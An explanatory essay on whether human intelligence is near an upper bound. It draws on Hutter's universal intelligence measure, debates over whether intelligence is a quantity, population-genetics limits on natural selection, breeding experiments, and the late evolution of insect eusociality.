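# Is human intelligence near an upper bound?

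## What would it mean for human intelligence to be near an upper bound?

An upper bound on intelligence is a level of ability that nothing of a given kind can exceed. Whether humans are near one depends on how much better at thinking anything else could be. The question gained practical importance in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine would design better machines and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good's argument works only if intelligence can go well beyond the human level. If people are already close to the best that any mind can do, a machine that matched them could improve only a little further.

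How far human intelligence could be surpassed depends on what intelligence is, and a definition written for people will not work for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on experts' informal definitions to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition depends only on performance, so it applies to both brains and computers. Legg and Hutter rejected the IQ scale for this purpose because an IQ score only places a person within a group. Scores normally have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so roughly one person in 740 scores 145 or higher. But a score of 145 does not show how much better a mind could be. If everyone became far more capable and the testers recalibrated, the scores would look the same as they do now.

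Anyone who claims that machines cannot get far past "us" should also say whether "us" means the median person or a large group of experts, because the two are far apart. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses the median person as the mark for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, but the report sets a higher bar by requiring the system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem.

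### Four ceilings

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving out what the ceiling is a ceiling on. There are at least four candidates:

- any possible mind, with as much time, memory and energy as it likes;
- any physical machine, which has to obey the laws of physics and make do with finite resources;
- any brain built of neurons, however bred or engineered;
- anything that evolution could have reached from apes, by way of ancestors that all had to survive and breed.

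No limit on the list can be higher than the one before it, because a brain is one kind of physical machine, and the brains that evolution could have made from an ape's are a small portion of all possible brains. The limits may be very far apart, though, and people routinely offer evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

If human heads stopped getting larger as we evolved because larger heads made birth too dangerous, that would be good evidence about the intelligence evolution could produce from apes. It would be little evidence about a brain grown outside a womb, and none about a computer. Similarly, an explanation of why birds fly no faster than they do would not have set a limit for aircraft. As the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) points out in *The AI Cargo Cult*, engineers were inspired by flapping wings but built a propeller bolted to a fixed wing, which is unknown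 in biology.

Logic and physics limit both people and machines, but the existence of these limits doesn't show that human intelligence is near them. For example, no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop, and no signal can travel faster than light. Genewein and colleagues list a number of such limits but acknowledge that they hardly help to predict whether a machine could do a particular thing, such as simulate a full human brain.

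In 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that the greatest mathematicians had failed to solve it since the 1930s. The result shows that people were not at the upper bound for physical machines in that part of mathematics, but it leaves open whether a better brain could have found the proof.

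Even "any physical machine" covers several limits that are easy to confuse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a method, of the available training data, and of the particular system from which a run of self-improvement starts. If AI progress stalled next year at about the level of a capable engineer, any of these could be the cause. Training data is especially suspect because people wrote so much of it, and a shortage could cause a plateau near human level that didn't reflect the limits of machines in general.

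### Hutter's scale

The clearest case for a ceiling on any possible mind comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, starts from the mathematical version of the definition above. An agent acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of acting, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Since no V exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1, no agent can score above 1.

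The agent with the highest score is Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more credence, revises those credences as observations arrive, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI in full, so real machines can approach its score but not reach it.

Hutter remarks that, at face value, a maximum of this kind makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but humans could still be far below the maximum. In noughts and crosses, any attentive adult already plays the perfect strategy, so even the best conceivable mind would only draw with them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move whose worst outcome is best. There are far too many lines for anyone to do this, and Hutter thinks that perfect play at Go would probably take more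 matter than the universe contains. Computer programs have shown that human champions are well short of perfect chess.

The same brain is at the ceiling in one game and far below it in the other because the games differ in size. An adult's perfect play at noughts and crosses reflects how small that game is, so a long list of tasks at which nobody can beat a person would not show that people are near any limit on intelligence. Some harder tasks also have low ceilings. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game whose rules favoured the other side, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

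Hutter leaves open where people stand on the full scale of intelligence. Hutter doubts that we are already near-optimal at reaching our goals but does not rule it out, partly because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once somebody identified the right goal. But dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people than dogs, in ways that speed alone does not explain, and Hutter sees "no good arguments why humans should be close to the top" of the biological scale, let alone of one that includes machines. This argument puts the burden of proof on those who think humans are near the top, but it does not measure how far from the top we are.

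Whether intelligence is "near" an upper bound depends on the units used to measure it. Hutter shows that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps every agent in the same order but makes the maximum infinite. Ord gives a more practical example of a system that improves from 99% to 99.9% correct. Its accuracy was already close to the maximum and rises by less than one percentage point, but its average run between mistakes grows from a hundred answers to a thousand, and that average has no upper limit.

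Hutter's scale has a deeper fault. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the idealised computer that runs the program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a suitable choice of this computer can bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum, and the score of any computable way of acting, which could be as simple as a thermostat's, as close as one likes to the maximum. The construction gives enormous weight to a world that rewards the agent normally while it follows one fixed set of rules, then gives no further reward once it departs from them. This choice of computer is contrived, but nobody had a convincing account of what the natural choice would be. Until someone supplies one, the formula cannot be used to tell how near people are to the top.

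Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone, because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. Bennett instead treats the thinker as part of its environment, derives upper bounds for intelligent behaviour on that basis, and concludes that AGI will be more limited than theorists have supposed. This conclusion leaves open how far humans are below the limit.

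### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a human position on the scale at all. Kelly argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, each with its own range, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). He says that to call a thought or an action intelligent is to evaluate it, much as one might call it moral or rational, and that such judgements do not rest on a single ranking of people, machines and animals.

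Kelly also asks why people could not be at the maximum already, given that every other physical quantity seems to be finite. This is a poor argument because a finite limit can still be far away, as the speed of light is for a sprinter. It also fits badly with the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, since there would then be no single maximum, and Kelly has to propose a separate limit for each dimension instead. Kelly has since become less certain. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) writes that we do not know whether intelligence is one thing or several, and hopes that a future theory will reveal how smart anything can get.

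The essayist Mike Brock gives the most exact version of the objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). He borrows the psychologist Joel Michell's test that a true quantity, such as length, has amounts made up of smaller amounts. IQ fails this test because the scale has no zero, and a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

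The comparison is a good one. A ranking can have a top without measuring amounts, as the Mohs scale does with diamond. But a ranking doesn't measure the distance between its items, and "near an upper bound" is a claim about distance. Brock's objection therefore counts against anyone who says that people are nine tenths of the way to the maximum, or that some machine is twice as intelligent as a person.

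We can still ask the question task by task. Single tasks often have their own units, such as the share of correct answers, the hours needed, or the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess uses such odds in its Elo ratings, where a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player's odds are about ten to one. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, similarly asks anyone who claims that a system reliably completes a certain class of tasks to show the tests. We also have to say what a test measures. Brock cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By that standard, two players who never lose at noughts and crosses may still differ in intelligence if one of them needed a thousand times as many games to learn it.

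If a machine beat people at every task on a list, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. Kelly predicts that no single entity will do this, because every design involves trade-offs and a general tool loses to specialised ones. Evidence can settle that prediction. The prediction is weaker than it looks, because a general machine could lose to a specialised machine at every task and still beat people at all of them.

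### What forecasts of AI take from the answer

Where the ceilings on intelligence lie affects whether AI progress slows as machines reach human level and how far they could then surpass people. If the ceilings are low, progress would level off just as machines caught up, and they would then differ from us mainly in speed, cost, number and access to information. Hutter points out that people could then record what a society of machines was doing and follow it in slow motion. If the ceilings are high, people might not understand the recording even when it was slowed down. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine where progress ends. Ord, however, warns against assuming that self-improving AI would stop only at perfect rationality. It might stop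 well short of that, and different runs might stop at different levels.

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 thought intelligence could probably exceed the human level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level, but only a 10% chance that this would happen within two years.

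Growing difficulty can slow progress without limiting how far it can go, so a forecaster has to treat the two separately. Mukunda's column stresses that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more, but this could be true whether the upper bound is near or far. Whether human intelligence is near an upper bound matters for people as well as machines. *How intelligent are we?* (2018), on the blog Technically Exists, observes that genetic engineering and brain–machine interfaces are much more valuable as ways to raise human intelligence if it can rise a good deal further.

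## How good is natural selection at finding better designs?

People sometimes argue that human intelligence must be close to the best available because natural selection had millions of years to improve it. This argument concerns the lowest of the four ceilings, the one on what evolution could have reached from apes, and it depends on how thoroughly natural selection searches. The rules of the search are simple enough that biologists can work out much of the answer with algebra. Now and then an organism passes on a gene with a copying error. Most errors do nothing or do harm. If carriers of an error leave more offspring than others do, the new variant tends to become more common, whether it helps or hinders later improvements, and it may eventually spread to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation.

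### The odds against a good mutation

In the 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a mutation that gives its carriers 3% more children than everyone else. That is a large advantage for a mutation (a selection coefficient, s, of 0.03), but the mutation still has only about a 6% chance of reaching fixation, which means spreading to the whole population.

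The odds are this poor because the mutation starts as a single copy. In a population of steady size, an ordinary copy of a gene leaves one copy of itself in the next generation on average, and this one leaves 1.03. If the actual number varies at random around that average (following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution), the chance of leaving no copies at all is e^(−1.03), or about 36%. More than a third of these excellent mutations therefore vanish in the first generation. The survivors are still rare and run nearly the same risk in the next one. Let P be the probability that the line of copies never dies out. It dies out only if the lines descending from each of the first carrier's copies all do, which gives

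1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

For small s the solution is close to P = 2s, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. It doesn't depend on the size of the population, because the mutation is most likely to be lost in the early generations, when there are only a few copies of it however large the population is.

A mutation that survives this stage and has an advantage of s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a whole population of N. Roughly half that time passes before the mutation becomes common, and the other half before the last alternatives disappear. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, the spread takes 768 generations. Making the population five times as large raises that to only 875, but cutting the advantage to a third triples the time. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates from the pattern of mutations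 in modern genomes that a human generation has lasted 26.9 years on average, so 768 generations is about 20,700 years. A 1% advantage in a population of a million would need 2,763 generations, or about 74,000 years.

The mutation also has to occur. At the error rate Yudkowsky assumes, one per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation occurs about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. Only about one in seventeen of these mutations spreads rather than being lost, so the average wait for a successful one is around 1,700 generations, or 45,000 years, before the spread begins.

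These figures describe a single new mutation. They don't limit how fast a whole trait can evolve, because many variants can spread at once in different genes, and sexual reproduction brings them together in the same individuals. Slowness is also a weak argument on its own, since a slow search can still find the best design given enough time. More importantly, natural selection leaves at least two shortfalls that extra time would not remove.

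### Improvements too small to spread

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a formula that covers small populations as well as large ones. A new variant's chance of fixation is approximately

2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

When N is large this reduces to Haldane's 2s. As s approaches zero it becomes 1/(2N), for a simple reason: people carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N has 2N copies, and if none has an advantage, each is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend. Selection makes a real difference only when 2s is well above 1/(2N). For a population of 10,000, the formula gives these values:

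| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 6% | about 1,200 times as likely |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 40 times |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 4 times |
| 0.005%, which is 1/(2N) | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.001% | 0.006% | 1.2 times |
| −0.001% (slightly harmful) | 0.004% | 0.8 times |

There is no sharp cut-off, but once s falls below roughly 1/(2N), the outcome depends mostly on chance, an effect biologists call genetic drift. An improvement that adds one child per hundred thousand is only about one and a half times as likely to spread through the whole population as a defect of the same size, and random changes to a working system produce far more defects than improvements. The drift barrier is the level of refinement beyond which selection cannot overcome drift.

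The N in Kimura's formula is best read as the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the number of living individuals because it reflects past bottlenecks and unequal breeding. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, put the range across all life at roughly ten thousand to a billion. Geneticists usually place the long-run human figure near ten thousand, at the bottom of that range. Single-celled ciliates such as *Paramecium* have effective populations of one to three hundred million, according to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, so selection could spread advantages among them that are thousands of times smaller than the smallest it can act on in humans.

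Lynch and Menor also worked out where a trait comes to rest. In their model, which leaves out sexual recombination, the long-run average of a trait is

(κ × θ_S + θ_N) / (κ + 1)

Here θ_S is the value that selection favours, θ_N is the value that mutation would produce without selection, and κ, which rises with population size, measures how strongly selection outweighs mutation and drift. If κ is 9, the trait settles nine tenths of the way from θ_N to θ_S and fluctuates randomly around that point, however long selection continues.

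Real organisms seem to behave somewhat like this. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the mutation rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, over a thousandfold range of sizes. We would expect this if selection keeps improving the accuracy of DNA copying until the next improvement is too slight to spread. The paper also notes that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which are further removed from a cell's basic energy supply, are on average about thirty times less efficient than those in central metabolism. This is probably because selection on them was weaker.

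### Designs that pay only when complete

The other lasting shortfall comes from the order in which improvements have to arrive. Yudkowsky imagines two gene variants, A and B, where B gives a 5% advantage but only to individuals who already have A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everybody has A, that chance rises to 10%. In practice B has to wait for A, and A has to spread through its own benefits. Unlike natural selection, a programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, even if none does anything useful until the last is in place.

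There are exceptions, because drift carries some useless variants to fixation, and one of these may later turn out to be the missing A. But drift favours no useless variant over any other, so a long run of steps in the right direction is very unlikely. Harmful steps on the way to something better are even less likely, except in very small populations.

An early arrangement can therefore become permanent. In the vertebrate eye, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina, behind the nerve cells that process their signals. The nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a gap, which causes the blind spot. Octopuses and squid, whose eyes evolved separately, have no blind spot because their fibres leave from behind. Reversing the vertebrate retina would take many coordinated changes to how the eye develops in the embryo, and a partly reversed retina would presumably work worse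 than either arrangement. How much the vertebrate arrangement impairs vision is debatable, since certain cells in the retina channel light through the layers in front, and the tissue behind the light-sensitive cells nourishes them.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is harder to defend as a good design. It controls muscles of the voice box, which is not far from the brain, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, passes under the aorta and goes back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In our fish-like ancestors the corresponding nerve took a direct route to the gills, passing behind an artery. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve along, and no series of small, useful changes would have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery. Brains may well have similar flaws that small changes can't fix. These would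 be much harder to spot than a misrouted nerve, because nobody has a better brain design to compare with ours.

### What the search does well

Natural selection makes up for some of its crudeness through the number of trials. Every organism is a test of its genes, and these tests have been going on for more than three billion years. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through about 236,000 generations in one human generation. One reader replied to *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that random trial and error is sensible when each trial takes few enough resources, especially with systems too complicated to understand. Yudkowsky accepts that biology is still ahead of engineering in some areas, since nobody can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly.

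Natural selection has produced some superb designs, such as ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the ATP that powers cells. A flow of protons turns a rotor, which drives the rest of the enzyme to make three ATP molecules per revolution. Laboratory measurements have put the energy-conversion efficiency of the part that makes ATP close to 100%, which leaves almost no room for improvement in that respect. ATP synthase meets every condition for a good result, since nearly all life depends on it, it is billions of years old, and for most of that time it evolved in very large populations of microbes.

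Vision is the other standard example. The rod cells we use in dim light can respond to a single photon, the least light any detector could respond to. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) therefore places human vision near the physical limit of sensitivity. The evidence that a person can notice a single photon is mixed. *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) reports that people shown photons one at a time detected them significantly more often than chance would explain. But *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (2025) cites another experiment that supports a minimum of two.

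The whole eye is also much less impressive than its rods. Its efficiency from the cornea to a signal in the retina is only 10% to 40%, according to *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022). Superconducting detectors can register more than 90% of photons, though they have to be kept extremely cold. One of the retina's main pathways then eliminates almost all single-photon responses, as *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* explains. This loss may be useful, since *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* describes it, in its title, as a trade-off for seeing contrast accurately. An animal navigating at night probably benefits more from a reliable picture than from detecting every photon.

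Organisms that seem close to a physical limit can turn out to be far from it when measured, as happened with *Escherichia coli*. This bacterium finds food by swimming in short runs, comparing the concentration of chemicals as it goes, and tumbling in a new direction sooner if things are not improving. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how precisely any cell could make such comparisons, given that molecules reach it at random. They argued that bacteria come close to the limit, and their argument inspired a whole field of research. For *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) tracked swimming cells and recorded the response of the signalling system inside single cells. They then compared the information that the system captured with the information available at the cell's surface. In shallow gradients the cells captured about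 1% and lost the rest to noise in their own chemistry.

The same cells capture only about 1% of the available information, but they climb gradients at close to the best speed possible with that much. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, adds that in simulations an ideal cell using all the available information would climb only a few times faster, so real cells may not need more. Still, *E. coli* has enormous populations and short generations, and it relies on this skill to find food. If 99% of the information can go unused even under these conditions, a trait's age and usefulness are not enough to show that it is near a physical limit.

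### What happens when breeders choose the target

Breeding experiments show how far deliberate selection can move a trait. The longest-running one started in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois began to select maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reviews the first 106 generations. The breeders developed separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, all from one ordinary variety, Burr's White. In each generation they analysed individual ears and kept roughly the best fifth as seed.

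Oil in the high-oil line rose nearly fivefold by generation 100, from 47 to 224 grams per kilogram. Protein in the high-protein line rose from 109 to 269. By generation 61, the averages were already outside the range found in unselected maize. The rise in oil slowed only modestly, from 2.2 grams per kilogram per generation over the first nine generations to 1.6 between generations 59 and 100. The low lines stopped making progress after generation 76, but oil content cannot fall below zero.

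Nobody at the start could have predicted so large a response from the variation in the original field. Dudley's main explanation is that a great many genes affect the trait and that the high-oil versions were rare. One set of estimates is that 69 sites in the genome affect the trait, and that the favourable version at each had a frequency of about one in five. If the sites varied independently, a single grain of pollen would have had about a one in 10^48 chance of carrying all 69 favourable versions. The best combination had almost certainly never existed, although nearly all its parts were already in the field. New mutations and interactions between genes probably helped as well. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) cites a study of a cross between the high and low lines that found about 50 regions of the genome affecting the trait, each with a small effect.

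This is why breeding is so much faster than Yudkowsky's example. The breeder doesn't have to wait for one new mutation to struggle up from a single copy, because selection acts at once on many variants that are already fairly common. Hill gives the standard rule for one generation:

response = heritability × selection differential

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* reports on mice bred for long shins relative to their weight. In one line, the chosen parents exceeded the average by 0.73 standard deviations (the selection differential), and each generation gained 0.29. About 40% of the parents' advantage therefore carried over, which is an estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on predictably. After 20 generations, the two selected lines had gained about five standard deviations. In another experiment,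 running in Germany since 1969, mice reached roughly double the normal litter size over more than 140 generations, according to *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*.

The hundred generations of maize would take about 2,700 years in humans, so strong selection could change a trait a great deal in a short time. This supports both sides of the argument. Natural selection could have pushed human intelligence a long way, but the experiments also show that a species can have the genetic potential to go far beyond its normal range and not express it until something selects for it.

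They don't show that Burr's White was a badly designed plant. As oil rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram in the later generations, starch fell from 435 to 336. A plant that had to fend for itself might well have left fewer descendants with that much oil, so the original level could have been close to the best for reproduction, though far below the most that maize could produce. How a trait responds to selection in each direction is a clue to whether natural selection has already acted on it. Hill notes that traits closely tied to reproductive success generally respond faster to selection downwards than upwards, as we would expect if natural selection had already made most of the possible gains.

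### Was abstract reasoning ever the target?

We should expect a trait to be near its optimum only where selection was strong compared with drift, lasted a long time, and acted on the trait itself, not just on something related. Even then, the optimum is only the best design for leaving descendants among those that evolution could reach by small, useful steps.

Selection on human brains seems to have been strong enough, and to have lasted long enough, to improve their design. Brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses a generation of 25 years for hominins, which gives 120,000 generations, ample time for many useful variants to spread one after another. But human populations were small throughout, so genetic drift would have largely determined the fate of any change that improved thinking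 a little but raised the number of surviving children by less than about 0.005%.

Natural selection has had too little time to produce much specifically for algebra, formal logic or theoretical physics, so the abilities we use for these subjects evolved for other purposes. Writing is about 5,000 years old, which is fewer than 200 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. Even Yudkowsky's mutation, which has an unusually large advantage, needs 768 generations to spread.

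Selection for everyday skills surely improved abstract reasoning to some extent, or people could not do mathematics at all. Tracking an animal, planning for winter and working out who is lying may all draw on the abilities that a mathematician uses. But the overlap seems to be partial. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most choose wrongly. When the rule is that only adults may drink beer, most choose correctly, although the logic is the same. Psychologists disagree about whether people do better because they evolved a talent for catching cheats or just because they know the rule, but either way they are much worse at the abstract version than at one they could meet in daily life.

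Selection on reasoning may also have fluctuated, with cleverness more useful in some centuries and places than in others. Kimura showed that such fluctuations make a beneficial variant less likely to reach fixation. If the variant's average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage between generations, and 1% of gene copies carry it, its chance of fixation is only about 3%, even in a very large population. If the same average advantage were steady, fixation would be almost certain. A larger or busier brain also has drawbacks, so selection could have stopped improving our reasoning once further gains no longer led, on balance, to more children. On this evidence, abstract reasoning has more in common with the oil in Burr's White than with ATP synthase, though nobody can run the breeding experiment to find out how much further it could go.

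## What does the late origin of eusociality show?

Natural selection can take a very long time to produce a very good design. Insect colonies are among the most successful arrangements in the animal kingdom, yet insects had existed for at least 250 million years before the first colonies evolved. Minds much better than ours may likewise be possible but not yet have evolved.

Biologists call this way of life eusociality, meaning "true sociality". *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* gives the usual definition: generations overlap, group members cooperate in caring for the young, and many members do not breed, either for a time or for life. In a honeybee hive, one queen lays nearly all the eggs while thousands of her daughters feed the larvae, collect food and guard the entrance. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*,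 use a stricter category, obligate eusociality, in which early development commits each animal to its caste, so a worker can never leave to found a colony of its own. Many paper wasps meet only the looser definition, because a worker can often replace a queen that dies.

### How late, how often and how successful

The oldest insect fossils are a little over 400 million years old, and DNA estimates put the origin of insects nearer 480 million years ago. Most biologists think termites were the first insects to become eusocial. *Hemimetabolous genomes reveal molecular basis of termite eusociality* (Harrison, Jongepier and colleagues, 2018) dates this to around 150 million years ago, when termites evolved from cockroaches, and places the first eusocial ants and bees about 50 million years later. More recent work on ant genomes dates ant colonies to over 150 million years ago, so termites may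 not have been first. Either way, insects existed for roughly 250 to 330 million years before any became eusocial.

After eusociality first appeared, it evolved repeatedly. John Hartigan's commentary *Social Insects and Evolutionary Convergence* (2017) quotes a count by the entomologists Amy Toth and Sandra Rehan: once in the ants, four times in the bees, once or twice in the family that includes hornets and paper wasps, and once in another wasp family. It also evolved separately in termites, a few aphids and thrips, one Australian beetle and some sponge-dwelling snapping shrimps, and many biologists also count the naked mole-rat. Still, the biologists Edward O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler found eusocial species in only 15 of about 2,600 insect families, as the Harvard Gazette (2005) reported.

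Only about 2% of insect species are eusocial, but *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes* (2024) puts their share of the total weight of insects at over half, and *Putting hornets on the genomic map* (2023) puts it at 75%. The higher figure needs some caution, because Wilson (2008), in *One Giant Leap*, gives a share of over three quarters for a single patch of rainforest near Manaus in Brazil, which is a poor guide to the world's grasslands and cold forests.

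Hölldobler and Wilson's book *The Superorganism*, described in Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008), put the number of social creatures on Earth a million years ago, mostly insects, at 1,000 trillion. A newer and better estimate for ants puts today's ants alone at about twenty times that number. According to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), the researchers who made it took counts from over 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and scaled them up by type of habitat. Together, the world's ants weigh about a fifth as much as its people.

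### The argument from lateness

Anyone who doubts that humans are near a ceiling can turn these facts into an argument:

1. Living in colonies brings enormous advantages.
2. The ingredients, such as nests, parental care and chemical signals, existed long before the first colony.
3. Evolution nevertheless took hundreds of millions of years to combine them.
4. So evolution can miss an enormously advantageous design for hundreds of millions of years, even when the ingredients are available.
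5. The absence of animals smarter than us is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible.

How weak depends on a single probability. Let q be the chance that evolution would by now have found a much smarter design if one were reachable. If there is a ceiling just above us, evolution was certain to find nothing. If there isn't, it had a 1 − q chance of finding nothing. The fact that it found nothing therefore favours a ceiling by

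1 / (1 − q)

This number is a likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds someone gave a ceiling beforehand gives the odds they should accept afterwards. Here is what it does to two people, one of whom starts at 50% and the other at 20%:

| q | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% | 22% |

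Someone who thinks evolution searches thoroughly will choose a q near 0.9, and should count the absence of smarter animals as considerable evidence that human intelligence is near an upper bound. With a q of 0.1, that absence should barely change their view. The late origin of eusociality matters to this argument only as evidence that q is low.

To get a value of q from the delay, we need a model of the search. The simplest assumes that discoveries happen at random at a constant rate, with an average wait of T years. The chance of finding nothing in t years is then e^(−t/T), which makes the likelihood ratio e^(t/T). Suppose T is 300 million years, about as long as insects took to become eusocial. If the search for better minds began with the first animals that had brains, about 500 million years ago, the ratio is about 5 to 1. If it began when our ancestors' brains started to expand, about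 three million years ago, the ratio is 1.01 to 1. The second starting point fits the lowest of the four ceilings better, since that ceiling concerns what evolution could have reached from apes. But with that starting point, the insect figure has little effect on the ratio, which would still be only 1.1 to 1 if T were 30 million years.

One delay is also very little data for estimating an average. If a random process took 300 million years the one time we observed it, a 95% confidence interval for T runs from about 80 million to 12 billion years. A search of 500 million years would favour a ceiling by several hundred to one if T were at the low end of that range, but by only about 1.04 to 1 if T were at the high end. So even if every premise is true, the lateness of insect colonies constrains q very little.

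### Was evolution slow, or were the conditions missing?

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Eusociality may have been nearly impossible for most of those 300 million years and fairly easy afterwards, in which case most of the delay was the time before the right conditions arose. Biologists have proposed several such conditions, and the evidence for some of them is good.

One leading theory is that workers evolved where females mated with a single male for life. A gene that makes a daughter stay at home can spread if her help produces enough additional siblings, because they may carry the gene too. If she gains b siblings at a cost of c offspring of her own, the gene spreads when

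b / c > r(offspring) / r(siblings)

Here r is relatedness, which measures how likely a relative is to have inherited the same gene copy. It is 0.5 for offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) explains that when the mother has only one mate, it also averages 0.5 for siblings. This holds even in ants, bees and wasps, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs, because a female's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. Natural selection then favours helping if it adds even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring the helper forgoes. If the mother has two equally successful mates, average relatedness to siblings drops to 0.375, and the threshold rises to 1.33 siblings per offspring. With many mates, the threshold approaches two.

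Researchers who reconstructed the family tree of ants, bees and wasps inferred that all eight origins of eusociality in the group occurred in species whose females mated once. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that we would expect roughly this result even if the number of matings made no difference, because most ancestral species in the group seem to have mated once. Similarly, all eight origins occurred in species whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs, because every species in the group has such males.

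*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) presents a more recent model in which monogamy has an important but smaller role. Eusociality could in principle evolve where females have two or even three mates, if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in one paper wasp species, however, it could spread only if females mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season.

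Wilson emphasises the nest instead. In every species at an early stage of eusociality, the group protects a lasting nest within reach of dependable food. Nearly all of the several thousand species of bark and ambrosia beetles live in dead wood that soon rots. The one species known to be eusocial cuts tunnels in living eucalyptus trees, where the tunnels can last up to 37 years. The few eusocial aphids and thrips live inside galls, swellings of plant tissue that provide both food and shelter.

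The pattern is just as striking in wasps and their relatives. Wilson counts at least seven origins of eusociality among the 50,000 to 60,000 known species of stinging wasps, bees and ants, many of which build nests and stock them with food. He finds none among more than 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and similar insects, whose females travel from victim to victim laying eggs, and none among 5,000 species of sawflies and horntails. If each origin had been equally likely in any of these species, the chance of all seven falling in the stinging group would be about one in 400. This calculation is rough, because it uses today's species counts and treats the origins as independent, but the clustering is very unlikely to be an accident.

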